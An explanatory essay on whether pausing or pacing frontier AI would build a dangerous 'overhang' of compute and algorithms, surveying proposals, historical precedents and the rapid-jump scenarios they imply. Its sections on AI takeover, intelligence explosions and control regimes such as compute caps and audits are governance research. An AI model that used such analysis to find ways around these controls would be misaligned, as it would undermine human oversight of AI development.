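Suppose a laboratory's chips grow 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity recently did, and its software becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Without any restriction, its effective compute would grow about ninefold a year, or 83-fold in two years. The effect of a two-year restriction depends on what it stops:

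| What stops for two years | Gain in effective compute meanwhile | Jump afterwards | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above today's size | 12× | 6.8× | None |
| All better models, but not research | None | 83× | None |
| All better models, with software gains at half speed | None | 24× | 7 months |
| All better models and all software research | None | 6.8× | 14 months |
| Models, research and growth in chips | None | None | 24 months |

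A limit on the size of training runs builds up only a hardware overhang, because laboratories can still use better methods in runs of the permitted size. A ban on all better models also builds up a software overhang, unless research stops too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 6.8-fold jump would add 12 or 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and an 83-fold jump about 29. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are 16 points apart.

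These figures are upper limits on the jump at the assumed growth rates, because a laboratory may not be able to put all its additional chips into one run immediately, and methods it has tried only on smaller models may not work as well on the larger one.

### The conditions for a jump

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman gives two conditions for rapid progress after a limit on training compute. First, the limit must end suddenly or laboratories must evade it. Second, progress must be able to catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

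A limit could end suddenly because it expired, a court struck it down or a rival country's progress alarmed the government. Stein-Perlman considers this plausible but far from inevitable. He advises governments to plan for what follows a ceiling, for instance by raising it gradually or auditing the safety of training runs. In the example above, if the ceiling rose 2.6-fold a year from the third year onwards, developers could never use the accumulated 6.8-fold increase.

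How far progress could catch up is harder to judge. In one simple model, progress follows an underlying curve, and laboratories return to it once the limit ends. In another, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is between the two. He asks how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If software improves 3.5-fold a year, using methods five years older would have cut the training run's effective compute about 500-fold. More chips alone would therefore not have been enough to catch up.

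AI companies also learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a company that had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. New models bring in revenue, attract staff and speed up research, and a pause would interrupt all of this.

Stein-Perlman doubts that laboratories would respond to a limit by improving algorithms faster. He suspects that staff cannot easily switch from enlarging training runs to improving methods, and he does not think a lack of money is holding back work on methods. A commenter under *Cruxes for overhang* disagrees, arguing that companies neglect efficiency gains that are hard to find while they can simply use more compute. The commenter expects a limit to push companies to look for those gains, some of which would also work at larger scales later. DeepSeek's success with far fewer chips than its rivals gives this argument some support.

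Another commenter points out that a limit on training does not limit how many copies of a model can run. GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but can run on about eight. If the number of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world could run 6.8 times as many copies of the same model after two years, even if the limit were never lifted.

### Catch-up growth in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical precedents. He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. He found no good example of overhang.

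The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. These engines were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958, and so little money was at stake that nobody hurried to build a car with one. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend before progress stopped again.

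The other cases are weaker:

- The capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up with its trend, but the cause was technical. The next generation of cables needed three design changes at once.
- Particle accelerators improved in bursts as new designs replaced exhausted ones, again without any ban.
- Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make. Heninger could not find comparable data on costs.
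- Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. They do not expect costs to fall to where the trend of the 1960s would have taken them by now.

Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Bans seldom end completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different sources, but strict guidelines replaced it a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back. And it reduces demand for the technology's main inputs, so those inputs improve more slowly.

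People who expect an overhang can argue that AI chips would keep improving during a pause, as jet engines did. Heninger replies that fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for Google's own AI chips. Who is right depends on what the ban covers. A ban on large training runs alone would leave much of the demand in place, because companies also need chips to serve users. Heninger's search is good evidence that a pause does not normally lead to a jump, but none of the cases he describes had an input that grew as fast as the stock of AI chips.

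### How long an overhang takes to use up

The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) argues that even a real overhang would not necessarily make a pause harmful. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that safety researchers learn most from models close to superhuman ability. Without a pause, they might have a couple of years with such models. A pause would take away much of that time only if laboratories used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. Even then, the pause would give people more time to prepare if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended.

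According to the post, such a rapid catch-up is unlikely because a pause would slow every input to AI progress. Companies would invest less in chips, research and the tools for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the work delayed by the pause also has to happen in sequence, so it could take nearly as long afterward as it would have taken without a pause.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* offers some support. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. On that basis, a 6.8-fold increase would add about ten months. A company that already had the necessary data centres, because it used them to serve customers, could probably avoid much of this wait.

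A commenter replied that the post's argument works only for a pause on nearly all AI research, which the commenter considered unrealistic. If the pause covered only the largest training runs, the commenter argued, about 90% of the overhang problem would remain. Existing models are valuable enough to sustain investment in chips and algorithms, and new companies could use the time to catch up with the leaders. This reply is stronger now that spending has grown and companies need huge numbers of chips just to run agents for customers. But it does not answer Stein-Perlman's point that laboratories learn from each larger run. A pause on training alone would probably leave most of the hardware overhang in place without allowing an instant return to the old trend.

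### Pacing the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace the frontier", or control how fast the most capable AI advances. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) contrasts this with a pause, after which he thinks progress would resume in a worse position. Pacing means going faster or slower depending on how well security and institutions are keeping up. It does not need a single end date, so it could avoid the sudden release that Stein-Perlman's first condition requires.

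In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest several rules. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the best models. Another would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish. They also suggest letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, or setting a maximum level of risk for outside assessors to enforce.

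*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) develops the idea of moving companies' compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Companies would first log and classify every job on their chips and regularly publish how much compute went to each purpose, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's illustration, the share of compute for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

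Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

### Whether the diverted chips remain an overhang

The chips that companies moved to other work would still be an overhang, because companies could move them back. A company that had cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute could increase its research compute 4.3 times without buying more chips. It would lose income from customers, which might discourage it in normal times but probably not in a race with a rival.

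A cap on the share of compute also becomes less restrictive as the total grows. If a company's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, 15% of it would equal the company's original research compute after about 18 months. Software research would slow in the meantime, because experiments to improve algorithms count towards the cap. The jump afterwards would therefore include fewer accumulated software gains than if research had continued at full speed.

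Other kinds of pacing would build up different amounts of overhang. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a version that bars anyone from training a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Companies could not use better training methods to get around this limit, so both chips and training methods would accumulate. At the growth rates in the example, six months would build up a threefold increase in effective compute. Post-training and scaffolds could still improve, since the limit does not cover them.

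Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For the same reason, ending the rule would release only a small overhang. In this example, 60 days of progress is a 1.4-fold increase in effective compute, compared with about fivefold for a nine-month lag.

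In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026) say they would ideally combine a cap on AI R&D compute, which slows research immediately, with a lag or freeze on the models used for research, which they expect to help more in the long term.

Companies could also get compute for safety work by serving customers less, instead of by cutting capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model and finds that this would not change when new capabilities arrive. It would therefore not hold back progress that could be released later. In the model's main case, making this shift early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. The result depends on how much safety research can achieve with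 more compute, which nobody knows.

### A reserve for the United States or fuel for a race

Parrack (2026), writing for Forethought in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, treats unused research capacity as an advantage. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. One leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The United States could therefore slow down, use part of its lead for safety and security, and still match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips. It could use the remaining chips to run AI for the economy and the military.

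Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if a similar reserve grew for years. Under Plan A, a deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 but keep building chips. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. A collapse in 2040 could shorten it to less than a day.

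Plan A would also build up a stock of unused algorithms. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. To deter this, each side would build its data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy a cheater's data centres, because it would lose its own as a result.

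How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly be disastrous at any speed, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could create the danger. Forethought leans towards first limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, partly because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade countries to destroy them. It concedes that larger models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller models with more efficient but unreadable reasoning.

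Parrack's argument is compatible with Forethought's critique of Plan A. A reserve lets a country slow down without falling behind, but the larger the reserve gets, the more a country can gain by breaking an agreement.

### Software progress under a limit on chips

A limit on chips does not stop people from finding better algorithms. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, lists harm from an overhang among the risks of restraint, but he is more concerned that algorithmic progress will let any chips that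 escape control do more.

Software progress might slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons, which implies that software progress slows too. But Barnett found that many past inventions needed little compute. AI researchers could also make small experiments more productive.

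Governments could restrict the research itself. They already prohibit some research on chemical and biological weapons, and Carlsmith thinks a determined government could deter most forbidden AI research within its own borders. Verifying that a rival country has no secret project is much harder, because such research does not need huge, visible data centres. To be confident that nobody anywhere was doing it, governments would need surveillance that he considers frightening in itself and that could give dangerous power to whoever ran it.

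Restrictions on research could also hold back safety work. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability towards their cap, even if it also improves safety. And if countries have to show each other their methods to prove that a new model is safe, the leader may lose its advantage and secret projects may get better algorithms.

Carlsmith thinks that limits on compute could still prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, if many countries took part and tightened the limits as algorithms improved. With software gains of 3.5-fold a year, a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run, would have to fall to 4 × 10^25 after two years to keep capability constant. After six years it would be below the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used for GPT-3. About a hundred H100 chips could do that much computation in three months, so inspectors would have to find very small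 clusters.
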